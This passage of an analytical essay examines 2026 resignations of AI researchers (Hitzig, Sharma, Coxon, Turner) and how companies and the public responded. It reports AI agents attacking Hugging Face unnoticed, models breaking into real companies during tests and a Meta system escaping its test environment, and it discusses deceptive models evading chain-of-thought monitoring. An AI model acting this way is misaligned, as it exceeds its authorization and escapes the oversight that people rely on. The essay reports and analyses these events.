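OpenAI announced the advertisements on 16 January, more than three weeks before Hitzig resigned. Two years earlier, Sam Altman had called advertising a "last resort", according to Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the 'world is in peril'*. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* (2026) attributes the change to money, citing leaked documents that projected a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. Fortune (2026) cites a report that OpenAI expected advertising to bring in "low billions" of dollars that year.

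The test covered adults in the United States who used ChatGPT's free version or its cheapest subscription, according to OpenAI's announcement (2026). Free users could refuse advertisements if they accepted fewer messages a day. OpenAI would choose each advertisement using the current conversation, past conversations and the user's responses to earlier advertisements, according to Business Today (2026), although users could turn personalisation off. The company promised not to place advertisements near sensitive subjects such as mental health, and never to sell conversations to advertisers.

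These terms deal with part of Hitzig's worry, since advertisers cannot read anyone's conversations. But OpenAI reads them on the advertisers' behalf to decide what to show, and Hitzig was afraid of what the company itself might do with the archive. Its rule about sensitive subjects helps while it is in force, but she doubted that such rules would last. The Decoder's *OpenAI researcher quit over ads because she doesn't trust her former employer* describes her objection the same way, as did most of the press. She had left reporters much less to guess at than Sharma had.

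OpenAI did not immediately respond to CNN, and it does not appear to have answered the essay since. Altman had defended the advertisements a week earlier, in reply to a Super Bowl commercial in which Anthropic attacked them. He called the commercial deceptive and argued that advertising pays for free access. Hitzig agreed that free access was worth paying for, but argued that OpenAI could pay for it in other ways or advertise under rules that someone else enforced.

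### What each company could have done

Anthropic's managers may have gone back to Sharma's two documents and acted on them, but nobody outside the company could tell. A customer or legislator who had only the letter would not know what to ask Anthropic to change, and Anthropic could not have shown them that it had made the change. The company could not sensibly deny the charge either, because every business with competitors faces some pressure to set aside its values. In public, it could do little more than thank him and correct his job title.

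OpenAI had more choices. It could have cancelled the test, adopted one of Hitzig's three proposals, stopped using past conversations to choose advertisements, or invited outsiders to check that advertising had no effect on the answers. Anyone could have seen whether it did any of these. It could also say nothing, and apparently did. OpenAI had quickly dropped its non-disparagement clauses in 2024, when its own staff were angry and the change cost it little. Advertising was worth billions, and there is little sign that Hitzig's former colleagues protested.

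Hitzig also made her case after the test had begun, when the company would have had to reverse a decision instead of postponing one. Her essay does not mention any attempt to change the plan from inside, though she may have made one. As far as the public record shows, she was specific only after she resigned, while Sharma was specific only before resigning.

A general warning has some merit. If Sharma was right that the trouble lies in constant pressure, no single decision would have conveyed it, and Anthropic could have reversed whichever one he named and carried on as before. Hitzig's specific objection runs that risk, since OpenAI could abandon advertising and still make ChatGPT more flattering to sell subscriptions. But Sharma could have included one example to give readers some idea of how serious the pressure was.

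### What happened afterwards

OpenAI continued the advertisements and later updated its original post to say that it was extending the test to Canada, Australia and New Zealand and hoped to reach many more countries that year. It repeated that its principles were unchanged. Hitzig had asked for a binding structure and had written that "a blog post of principles" would not be enough. She had predicted that the rules would weaken gradually, so the expansion does not show that she was wrong about the danger.

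On 10 February, the day after Sharma's letter, Anthropic published a report on whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, might sabotage its users' or developers' work in ways that could lead to a catastrophe. The company judged the risk "very low but not negligible", and admitted that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed one of its danger thresholds. South First's *A coincidence that felt consequential* (2026) points out that Anthropic had promised such reports when it launched an earlier model, Opus 4.5, so the timing is no evidence that his letter prompted this one. Anthropic also rewrote its safety policy later that month, but no public evidence connects that change with his departure.

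### The other departures that week

Several other people left AI companies at about the same time. Tony Wu and Jimmy Ba, two founders of Elon Musk's xAI, announced their departures within a day of each other, so half of its twelve founders had now left. At least five more employees left that week, and Musk said that he had reorganised the company and had to part ways with some people. On Tuesday the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a safety executive who had opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT. OpenAI accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". OpenAI also said that her dismissal had nothing to do with the concerns she had raised. The next day Platformer reported that OpenAI had disbanded the mission alignment team.

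Tech Brew acknowledged that turnover at large technology companies is normal, but thought so many prominent exits in a few days pointed to an ethical problem. It described the departures as people responsible for safety leaving over ethical concerns. That fits Hitzig fairly well and Sharma loosely, but not Wu and Ba, who posted friendly farewells and gave no such reason.

Alternatively, much of this may have been ordinary turnover. AI companies compete hard for a small number of experienced people, and investors are eager to fund new ventures, so researchers change jobs often. Hawley mentions three others who had recently left Anthropic. Harsh Mehta and Behnam Neyshabur left to "start something new". Dylan Scandinaro, a safety researcher, became OpenAI's head of preparedness and wrote that AI carried risks of "extreme and even irrecoverable harm". His concern resembled Sharma's, but he joined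 the company that Hitzig was about to leave, which would be hard to explain if safety researchers were simply leaving careless companies for careful ones.

The dates also made the departures look more like a wave than they were. OpenAI had dismissed Beiermeister in early January, and she was included only because the newspaper reported it that week. More importantly, the reports counted the people who left but not how many safety researchers stayed or how many leave in a normal month. Without those figures, nobody can tell whether safety researchers were leaving faster than other staff, let alone whether ethics was the reason.

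Turnover explains how many people leave better than it explains what they say. Hitzig named the decision that drove her out, and Sharma planned to study poetry. A shortage of AI researchers does little to explain either. Turnover and protest can also both contribute to departures. A researcher who can easily find another job gives up less by resigning on principle, so strong demand for researchers should increase both ordinary and principled resignations. Protest resignations could therefore become more common even if the companies were behaving no worse than before.

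## Coxon in September 2026: a resignation that current employees endorsed

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on Tuesday 8 September 2026 and gave his reasons in seven posts on X. He was almost unknown outside the industry and his warning was nearly as general as Sharma's, but it drew a far larger audience than Sharma's or Leike's, and politicians in two countries responded within days. Two safety researchers still employed at Anthropic also said publicly that he was right about the danger, whereas a senior colleague had only praised Sharma's work when he left.

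### A pretraining researcher at two companies

Coxon was a 27-year-old Briton who had studied mathematics at Cambridge after winning two medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad. At school he had read *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book on how machines smarter than people might escape control. According to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal profile, he worked in commodity trading before joining OpenAI in 2023 through a six-month residency for researchers new to AI.

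At OpenAI he worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code before other researchers teach it how to behave. Will DePue, a former colleague, told the Journal that "Jacob is building the brain" and called him a "normal researcher" with the usual worries of people who know the technology well. Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* lists him as a core contributor to GPT-4o, the model OpenAI announced in the week Leike left.

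Coxon was slow to act on his fears. He noticed when Kokotajlo and other safety researchers left OpenAI, but assumed that governments would slow development down if necessary. A friend tried to persuade him that pretraining could be dangerous for the world and that he should do something else, but he kept working on it.

Coxon moved to Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of its reputation for safety, and stayed four months. Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, a Greek summary of his first interview with the Journal, reports that he found the company's efforts sincere. But he had come to think that no company could responsibly build AI that surpasses people at most tasks unless governments intervened or the whole industry slowed down. He switched from pretraining to safety research a week before he resigned, but still had what he called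 a "feeling of impending doom".

Coxon left the industry after trying the company with the best reputation for safety, whereas Hirschman's circulating customers move from one firm to another. Nothing public suggests that he first argued for a policy change inside Anthropic, and in four months he would have had little time to do so.

### The seven posts

Coxon began by writing that neither of his employers was "acting responsibly", because they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". A self-improving system would do the research needed to build its own successor, which the industry calls recursive self-improvement. He said in *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), an AFP report in The Standard, that this could compress decades of research into months and produce highly dangerous systems by the end of 2027.

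In his next post, he asked readers not to underestimate the technology. He expected superhuman systems that could soon hack anything, transform any field overnight and acquire real power and resources. He based this on the progress he said everyone had already seen in each area.

In his third post, Coxon wrote the line that most reports repeated, that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all by the end ...". He denied that this was a marketing stunt and said that the companies' publicity understates the fear. According to him, many executives and senior researchers choose their words carefully to sound reasonable in the press, then admit in private how frightened they are.

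Readers might ask why they keep building it if they believe this. Coxon gave a different answer for each company. Many people at OpenAI "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", he wrote. People at Anthropic understand the risks well but are "locked in a race to get there first". They think nobody else will act responsibly, and conclude that they must build the technology themselves despite the danger.

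Anthropic's reasoning assumes that nobody can stop the other companies. If that is true, a careful company may well do more good in the lead than out of the race. But every company can reason the same way, and each one that speeds up gives the others a reason to do so too. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which people used to justify pressing ahead.

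In his fifth post, he called it an arrogant gamble to accept the race and enter its final stage, and said a private company should not launch one from its staff messaging service, Slack. He thought anyone who tries to solve alignment in a hurry should be extraordinarily confident that no better course exists. Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi* reproduces the whole thread in Turkish.

Coxon was optimistic that American companies could agree to limit their pace, because warnings such as the attack on Hugging Face had made an agreement more feasible. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and thought that doing so might require steps with serious drawbacks, such as a temporary ban on making models more capable.

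Coxon addressed the last post to researchers at the companies. He urged them to imagine how the next few years would really feel, and asked whether they wanted to start training a superintelligent system without a rigorous understanding of its mind. He said they could keep their heads down and tell themselves that it was happening anyway, or use "this moment to call for different conditions". Leike had also appealed to his former colleagues, but he had asked them to change one company's culture.

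In the thread, Coxon named no decision that either company should have made differently. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but he expected it to, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". So his charge of irresponsibility is about taking part in the race and doesn't depend on any particular lapse. He has rejected the label of whistleblower for the same reason, explaining that he gave away no secrets and only said in public what AI researchers say to one another. Unlike Sharma, Coxon made clear what he was afraid of, whom he blamed and what he wanted done, but he offered no proof.

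### What Hubinger and Marks confirmed

The most important reply came from Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. "Jacob is correct here", he wrote on X, and "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and that progress toward one was not clearly on track. Cal Newport, a computer scientist who writes about technology and culture, quoted the post in full and found such responses more shocking than the resignation.

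Hubinger's estimate is less startling than it looked to many readers. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, cites a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers by AI Impacts, a research group. The typical respondent put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly severe at 5%, and at 10% when the question was specifically about people losing control of it. Hubinger's estimate is close to the 10% figure, although his covered only ten years and the survey set no time limit.

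Hubinger's admission that there is no plan matters more than the probability. Nobody can check a probability of this kind, and a reader can dismiss it as one man's temperament. Whether Anthropic has a plan is a fact about the company, and it was Hubinger's job to know. He confirmed that an essential part of the work was missing, which Coxon could not have established alone after one week in safety research.

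Samuel Marks, who leads Anthropic's cognitive oversight team, wrote a longer reply in a personal capacity. He said that AI developers believe their technology could cause human extinction, possibly within a few years, and that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". He said they continue because of commercial incentives and because they think they are racing less responsible developers. He wrote that researchers can nudge AI systems towards better behaviour but have no method that reliably aligns them. The nearest thing to a plan, he said, is to make AI systems good enough at alignment training that they can align their successors better than people can align current ones. This is close to the automated alignment researcher that Leike and Sutskever proposed in 2023.

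OpenAI's Marcus Williams, who monitors the company's AI agents, gave a figure of 70% unless regulation or a coordinated slowdown intervened, according to the Free Press Journal. Joe Benton, who called Coxon's account "broadly accurate", had left Anthropic's safety team in late August for the evaluator METR, though some reports counted him among the Anthropic staff who backed Coxon.

Hubinger and Marks agreed with less than the headlines implied. They confirmed that people inside Anthropic fear for humanity's survival and do not know how to make superintelligence safe. They did not say that Anthropic was acting irresponsibly, and neither resigned. Marks wrote that he works there because he hopes his research will make the worst outcomes less likely. A reader could accept both statements and still think Coxon should have stayed.

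Even so, the endorsements made the resignation much harder to dismiss. As in Leipzig in 1989, though on a much smaller scale, a departure led people who were staying to speak up. Anthropic had been able to point out that Sharma was not its head of safety, but it could hardly say that Coxon misunderstood its safety researchers' views when the man in charge of alignment science had just agreed with him. TNW's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* noted that the company had issued no response of its own.

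### How many people saw it

Axios counted more than 115 million views of Coxon's post on 9 September, the day after he wrote it. On the afternoon of 10 September, Forlini (2026) put the total above 150 million in Fortune. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, compared the post's views with the 6.1 million for Leike's post and the roughly one million that Sharma's letter received in its first 48 hours.

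The Associated Press, in MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), reported that the posts had reached "more than 100 million people" overnight. The figure is almost certainly a count of views. X can count the same person more than once, and it counts people who scroll past without reading. The number of people who took in the warning must be a good deal smaller, and nobody outside X can say by how much. The comparison with Leike and Sharma is safer, since the same inflation affects all three and the gap is too wide to be explained by how X counts views.

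The news also reached people who do not normally follow AI. Gizmodo reported that it had frightened the singer Sheryl Crow. The publication said it was astonished by the size of the reaction, since it did not consider the story news.

### What else was happening

Coxon's predecessors warned a public that had little reason to be angry with AI companies. Lichtenberg argues that Hinton spoke when ChatGPT was five months old and most people were simply amazed by it, and that many readers saw the May 2024 departures as an internal quarrel at OpenAI. By September 2026, there were at least four other reasons for alarm.

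The most direct was the behaviour of the models. OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July without their developers noticing, and Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that its own models had broken into real companies during tests. It disclosed a fourth such incident the week Coxon resigned. The National, an Abu Dhabi newspaper, reports that a system at Meta had also got out of its test environment and onto the internet. Coxon's readers had therefore spent the summer reading about the kind of consequences that Leike's readers had to imagine when he wrote that OpenAI was neglecting security and monitoring.

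More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already signed the July letter on pacing development. A day or two before Coxon's posts, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, warned that the world was unprepared for a rapid rise in AI and said he expected developers to slow down voluntarily. Pachocki was far more senior than Coxon and still in his job, but his warning alone did not set off a comparable reaction.

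OpenAI had meanwhile begun releasing its most powerful model, Astra, which Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, greeted by saying "AGI has arrived". On the day Coxon resigned, OpenAI also told reporters that one of its models had made a mathematical breakthrough and that the company had begun training a system significantly more powerful than Astra. A warning that superhuman AI was close sounded more plausible that week than it had in 2023.

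Finally, many Americans had already turned against the industry for reasons unrelated to extinction. Lichtenberg cites polls showing that opposition to data centres, the warehouses of computers that run AI, became a majority view in February and March 2026. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey shortly before Coxon's posts, 64% said that building them rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about the price of electricity. Over the summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, a Republican and a Democrat who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. Concern about jobs and electricity bills had made AI a leading issue in the November midterm elections.

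Timing therefore explains a lot, but not why the public noticed Coxon rather than someone else. Benton had left the same company less than two weeks earlier to join METR. He had worked on safety rather than pretraining and held much the same opinion, but the press took little notice of him until Coxon had spoken. At some point after he left (the Journal's profile gives no exact date), Benton wrote on X that AI companies were racing to build machines much smarter than any human and that "we may not survive this". Coxon posted immediately, in plain words, and did not leave for another job.

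Coxon also had help. He told the Journal that he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice. Those people, including researchers at nonprofits that have warned about AI for years, quickly passed on his statements. His thread had early readers with large followings, which an unknown author needs to reach a wide audience.

### Hidden opinions and cascades

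The economist Timur Kuran has a theory of how an opinion can surface this suddenly. In *Private Truths, Public Lies* (1995), he used the term "preference falsification" for misrepresenting one's views because of what others might do or think. A researcher who believes her company is reckless may keep quiet because she expects colleagues to think her hysterical or disloyal. If her colleagues do the same, each of them underestimates how many agree, which gives them all another reason to stay silent.

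Kuran supposes that each person has a threshold, the number of others who must speak before she will. Imagine ten researchers who privately agree that their company is reckless. One will say so whatever happens, and two will speak once two others have. Six more have thresholds of three, four and so on up to eight, and the last will never speak. At first, only one researcher speaks. But if an alarming incident makes one of the two willing to speak after just one other person, she becomes the second speaker. That is enough to bring in a third, and each new speaker brings in the next until nine of the ten have spoken.

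This is a preference cascade. Nobody in the example changed their mind about the company, but an observer counting public critics the day before would have found only one, who would have looked like an eccentric. Kuran used thresholds like these to explain why almost nobody foresaw the 1989 revolutions in Eastern Europe, which also led Hirschman to revise his theory.

The reaction inside the companies fits the theory fairly well. People there already held the opinion, as Marks's account of his senior colleagues suggests and the July letter shows, but according to Coxon they toned it down for the press. After he spoke, others spoke more bluntly than they had before. The summer's incidents had presumably lowered their thresholds for speaking out.

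The fit with Kuran's model is imperfect because the opinion was not well hidden. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis had signed the 2023 statement on extinction, and surveys of researchers were public. More than a thousand employees had signed the July letter, so if there was a tipping point among staff, many had passed it before Coxon resigned. They had still mostly kept the details to themselves, such as a personal probability, or the fact that the company most associated with safety had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Few named employees volunteered such details after 8 September. Three people are enough to show that Coxon's posts made candour easier, but a cascade on Kuran's model would have involved many more.

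Preference falsification explains the public's reaction less well, because most people who saw the thread had probably never formed a view on superintelligence, let alone concealed one. Lichtenberg suggests another process, which Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein called an availability cascade. Someone expresses a fear, others repeat it, and it comes to seem more plausible because people hear it everywhere. Lichtenberg also draws on research which finds that such chains often start by chance, depending for example on which accounts share a post first. This would help explain why the public listened to a pretraining researcher after largely ignoring a famous scientist.

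When a cascade leads employees to stop hiding what they think, outsiders learn something about the opinion of people who work with the models. Public repetition of a warning is no evidence that it is true, and Lichtenberg points out that a cascade will amplify a true warning as readily as a false one. The 150 million views are therefore no evidence that AI is dangerous, but Hubinger's post is some evidence, because he knows the state of the research and his admission did not serve his employer's interests.

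### Politicians and companies respond

Within about 48 hours, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". In Britain, a former Treasury minister asked for a multinational treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed a ban on developing "out-of-control" models. None of the earlier resignations had drawn reactions from more than one party so quickly.

Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, wanted a law banning superintelligent systems. Reports differ on whether his bill came before or just after the posts. The National wrote that he had recently proposed it, while Huamani (2026), for the Associated Press, wrote that he would soon introduce it. Either way, he must have been working on it before Coxon resigned, so Coxon drew attention to the bill but did not inspire it. It does not appear to have become law by December, and President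 Donald Trump would have been unlikely to sign it. Trump said that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed, and later called anxieties about AI a "hoax". China's government dismissed the American executives' concerns as fearmongering.

Amodei said that he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed. Four days after the resignation, he published *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), an essay that called for outside evaluators inside the companies, coordination between companies on the speed of development, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the outside evaluators without waiting for its competitors. The Los Angeles Times article *SpaceX, Anthropic plan to share wealth with the public* (2026) reported that Altman, Musk and other technology leaders agreed that the industry should slow down. Altman also promised to match Anthropic on evaluators,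 and OpenAI partly kept this promise when it admitted outside assessors in November.

Coxon's posts probably explain only part of this, although the timing fits and the Wall Street Journal's profile presents them as the trigger after a growing number of worrying developments. Amodei and other Anthropic executives had already called on the industry to slow down, according to the Journal's first report on the resignation. Both companies had paused some of their training or testing over the summer because of what their models had done, and Anthropic had recently promised to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Brundage's proposals for outside scrutiny had been available for years, and Coxon's thread did not mention them. The posts most likely made it embarrassing for rival chief executives to stay silent that week, so they agreed in public on something they might otherwise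 have put off.

Huang said he admired Coxon's courage but doubted his claims about the future, and he condemned predictions of armageddon as irresponsible. Later in September he joined other executives at the White House to sign the accord that OpenAI would cite when it let its assessors in. It encourages companies to monitor their models during training, appoint an external auditor and set up an independent committee to receive reports. Trump's side called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. The accord responded to the demand for oversight that had grown since the summer, but not to the demand to slow down.

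The polls cannot show whether Coxon changed public opinion. In October The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026) cited an AP-NORC poll in which 64% of American adults thought that AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slowly, but it gave no earlier figures. In June, before Coxon resigned, the Pew Research Center had found that 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next two decades, up from 64% in 2024. Opposition to local data centres was 71% or more in the polls that Lichtenberg cited in September and about 73% in one that The National cited in October. The pollsters worded these questions differently, but there is no sign of a sudden change in the results.

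Companies seem to have understood that much of the anger was about money. On 18 October Anthropic said it would put 5% of its shares into a fund for the public benefit, if its stockholders approved, and named job losses as one of the problems the fund might address. Musk replied by promising every child in America a share in SpaceX. Anthropic's board could add another 2% for each 50% rise in the company's value, so the public would gain most from the fund if Anthropic grew quickly, which was nearly the opposite of what Coxon had asked for.

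### Doubts about Coxon

Some people suspected that the resignation was marketing, the same suspicion that Brundage had hoped to escape by leaving OpenAI. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public that autumn, and its staff would gain from a high price. Coxon replied that he had left before any of his Anthropic equity vested. Vesting starts after six months, and he left after four. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation", he told Axios. This is a good answer as far as Anthropic is concerned. A stunt would also have had to include Hubinger's statement that the company had no plan for its central safety problem, and few companies would approve that just before a share sale.

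Defenders of rapid AI development suspected that the departure was part of a coordinated plot to bring in global regulation that would favour the largest companies. They pointed out that some of the groups that had promoted Coxon's posts receive money from donors connected with effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with charitable giving and has long worried about AI. Coxon says that he made the decision before he asked anyone for advice, but outsiders cannot verify this. A temporary ban on improving models would be an odd way to favour the companies with the most capable ones, although it might also protect them from newcomers. If like-minded groups did help to spread the warning, that explains part of its reach but has no bearing on whether Hubinger and Marks described their work truthfully.

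Forlini complained that Coxon never answered the most essential question, which was what people should do about the danger. This was a little unfair, since he had mentioned agreements between companies and a temporary ban. But he did not say who would enforce either, how long the ban should last or what would end it. The thread gave frightened ordinary readers nothing to do, because only the last post asked for action and he had written it for researchers.

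The doubt that harmed Coxon most concerned his shares in OpenAI, his other employer. He had told Axios in September that he still owned them. NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro* reports an exchange at Stanford University on 9 November in which the political scientist Robert Reich asked whether the shares might damage Coxon's credibility and why he did not give them up. "I like money, bro", Coxon replied. "I agree, it's blood money." He added that he would donate it if he thought that would change anything. When Reich said that giving the money away would increase his moral authority, Coxon replied that Reich could also stop asking the question, and admitted that this was a dodge.

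After people ridiculed him on social media, he changed his mind and within days promised to donate the full value of the shares to AI safety organisations. He did not say which ones and has not disclosed how many shares he has. The shares may be worth a great deal if OpenAI goes public in 2027 as it plans. Until then, the promise costs him little, and nobody can check whether he has kept it.

His shares in OpenAI are weak evidence that he was insincere. If governments did what he asked, OpenAI would have to slow down and his stake would probably lose value, so he was campaigning against his own financial interest. Yet he had called the company reckless while waiting to profit from it, and his first explanation was that he liked money. People who had believed him because he gave up Anthropic's shares learned in November that he had not needed them. He would have kept more of the credit for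 that sacrifice if he had made the pledge before Reich asked.

### "A political problem now"

At Stanford, Coxon also said he was unsure whether he had been right to resign. He was not convinced that "staying and doing safety research" would have given him less influence, and he did not rule out returning to an AI company. He had moved to safety work only a week before he left, so he had barely begun to have that kind of influence when he gave it up.

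Ten days later he was outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco as the company's shares began trading. Anthropic had raised $81 billion in the largest stock market launch on record, at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, and ended the day worth $1.3 trillion. Protesters were calling for a ban on models that can build new generations of themselves. Coxon told AFP it was "insane" for profit-making companies to develop the technology. He accused Anthropic of planning to begin recursive self-improvement as early as the following year, and said it should refuse.

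He said he would ideally do safety research, perhaps at a nonprofit, but that there was not enough time for it to succeed. In September he had half hoped the companies would agree on a slower pace by themselves, but he no longer expected them to. He said only political action would slow them: "It's a political problem now, not a technical problem."

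## Turner, Robinson and Zarkesh in 2026: criticism aimed at different readers

Three other researchers who left AI companies in 2026 wrote for narrower audiences than Coxon and made more specific complaints. Alex Turner left Google DeepMind in June and directed much of his criticism at his own profession, accusing its leading figures of abandoning their promises about autonomous weapons. David Robinson left OpenAI around the end of September and explained in The Atlantic, a general magazine, why he thought the company's way of working was unsafe. Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic at about the same time as Coxon but waited until 1 December to publish a letter addressed to his former colleagues.

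### Turner's campaign inside Google

Turner had worked on AI safety at Google DeepMind for more than two years, but his campaign began over immigration enforcement. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, Turner (2026) recounts that US Department of Homeland Security officers shot two people dead in January 2026, and that he then learned Google sold cloud services to agencies within the department. He wrote to Sundar Pichai, Demis Hassabis (then DeepMind's chief executive) and the head of Google Cloud, urging them to stop the sales, but none of them replied.

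A larger dispute began in late February, when the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let it use Claude for all lawful purposes. This would have removed the limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance in Anthropic's contract. Anthropic refused, and the government labelled it a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with military contractors. Turner expected Google to face the same demand and give in. DeepMind's founders had sold the company to Google in 2014 on the condition that no military would use its technology, and in 2018 DeepMind and several of its leaders had publicly pledged not to take part in lethal autonomous weapons. But in 2025 Google had deleted the bans on weapons and surveillance from its AI principles, in an announcement that Hassabis co-wrote.

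Turner's plan relied on the threat of exit, which Hirschman thought made voice effective, but Turner did not think his own exit would frighten anyone. He judged that Google would shrug off losing a hundred ordinary research engineers, but that losing a few people it could not replace might change Pichai's mind. He also saw that if several such people promised to leave together, Pichai could offer some of them enormous bonuses to stay, and once a few had accepted, the rest would doubt that leaving could achieve anything. Turner therefore settled on one man, Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, who co-led its work on Gemini and had signed the 2018 pledge.

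About 250 colleagues signed Turner's petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed the two limits Anthropic was defending. In March Dean also signed a court brief supporting Anthropic, after Turner approached him. According to a New York Times article that Turner quotes, the Google signatures on the brief added to some officials' fears that the company would back out of a military contract, as it had in 2018. Turner had recruited 8 of the 18 signatories from DeepMind, so he can fairly claim a small part in the Pentagon's hesitation.

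Turner spent some of his holiday writing a 25-page counteroffer for Google to put to the Pentagon. It would have required appropriate human control over each use of force and barred the military from using Google's AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. It would have allowed work on missile defence and logistics. Seven senior employees would have reviewed military contracts and advised the chief scientist. Management could have overruled them, but a yearly report to the AI staff would have disclosed it. Turner thought Google had quietly weakened its 2018 principles, and he wanted to make that harder to do again.

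Dean had lunch with Turner on 17 March but did not take up Turner's suggestion that he lead the review body. Turner messaged Hassabis two weeks later, and Hassabis told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. One of them sent Turner to more junior colleagues, who liked it but said that an answer would take months. When he pressed the senior staff for a decision, they stopped replying. Meanwhile, managers had assured him that Google would never accept the Pentagon's terms. He wrote a memo explaining why he thought it would, but as far as he could tell it persuaded none of them.

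News of the deal came out on 27 April. It let the Pentagon use Google's AI for "any lawful government purpose". The contract said that the system should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Turner regards this wording as unenforceable. According to NDTV's *Google DeepMind Employee Reveals Why He Quit Company*, the contract gives Google no right to veto the government's lawful operational decisions. Google never announced the agreement to its staff, and Turner learned of it late at night from a group chat. He resigned and left on 9 June.

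Turner has published a more detailed record of raising concerns internally before leaving than any other researcher in these cases, though it gives only his side. He quoted nobody's private words without permission and warned readers that they could not verify his account of private conversations.

### Google's answer and Turner's disappointment

A Google spokesperson told Business Insider that the company had been receptive to Turner's ideas, according to Antena 3's Romanian report *Un inginer de la Google a demisionat din cauza acordului companiei*. That may be true of the junior policy staff, but it is an odd description of managers who did not answer his messages. In May the company had said it remained committed to the view that AI should not be used for domestic mass surveillance or unsupervised autonomous weapons. That statement closely follows the contract's wording but does not make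 it binding.

Hassabis defended the change of principles in an interview that Turner quotes. He said the world had become more dangerous, companies needed to work with democratic governments, and DeepMind's principles had always meant weighing benefits against harms. Turner answered that a principle has to rule something out in advance, or people will talk themselves out of the principle when the benefits look large. He added that Google cannot weigh the harms of classified uses it will never hear about.

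Turner's own essay includes evidence that Google's ethics process still had some value. In February the company withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, although it officially blamed a lack of resources. Turner accepts that the review sometimes works, but argues that it needs a named project to examine, which a general licence for all lawful uses doesn't provide.

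Turner was most disappointed in people who shared his views. When the Pentagon threatened Anthropic, he was in Paris at a conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Stuart Russell, who had campaigned against autonomous weapons for a decade, agreed to seek a statement from the association, and its interim director promised to poll the members. The association held no poll and issued no statement. Yoshua Bengio's office declined to make one. Turner argues that even if these men were saving their influence for a better moment, that would not explain why the association also ignored his requests for private introductions to Google's managers.

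Turner's complaint about Dean is harder to assess. He infers from the contract's lack of binding limits that Dean never threatened to resign. But Turner concedes that the Pentagon would have refused his own proposal, in which case even a serious threat from Dean might have left Google to choose between signing without limits and walking away. The inference is stronger if, as Turner believes, OpenAI obtained somewhat firmer terms. His complaint about Geoffrey Hinton is weaker, because he never spoke to Hinton, who was attending the conference remotely, and Hinton had publicly said a year earlier that he was very disappointed by Google's change of policy.

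Dean left Google in August to start a company with three colleagues. Pichai reportedly tried over several meetings to keep them, which suggests Turner was right about Dean's leverage. Turner congratulated Dean on honouring his pledge but admitted that nothing public connected his departure to the Pentagon. If Dean objected to the contract, he left without saying so, more than three months after a threat to leave could have affected it.

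### What Turner's readers did with the essay

Turner made his case slightly differently for each audience. He published his essay on 15 July on his own site and on LessWrong, and wrote a shorter version for Transformer, a publication about AI policy. On Substack, where he writes as turntrout, he reposted a thread for a general audience that reduced the story to a broken promise about killer robots and mass spying.

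The forum version includes a technical argument for alignment researchers, who hope to catch a deceptive model by reading its chain of thought, the working it writes out before it answers. On a closed military network, Google's staff could not see that working, and by default nobody trained to look for deception would be reading it. A model with hostile aims would be weakly supervised there, and close to powerful people and weapons. The argument links a dispute about military ethics to the danger that most of those readers already feared.

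Turner's Transformer article, *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit*, makes demands of lawmakers and companies. Turner argues that society cannot rely on principled individuals to stand firm, and asks for binding contracts, independent auditors, review bodies that managers cannot quietly dissolve, and eventually legislation. Hassabis had told his biographer that he gave up on formal safeguards and chose to earn a seat at the table, and Turner asked what that seat had produced.

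Readers on LessWrong mostly praised Turner, though one thought his expectations of the executives were almost naive. A moderator noted that the essay was partly an attempt to have DeepMind "socially punished", which is about the only penalty a profession can impose by itself. Its members can turn down jobs or stop treating a company's safety staff as proof of its good intentions. One commenter, a young engineer who had long dreamed of working at DeepMind, wrote that the essay had made them take a step back. Turner had no job and had declined an approach from OpenAI's safety team. Another commenter suggested that an AI safety organisation should fund him, so that people still inside would know they would have support if they left.

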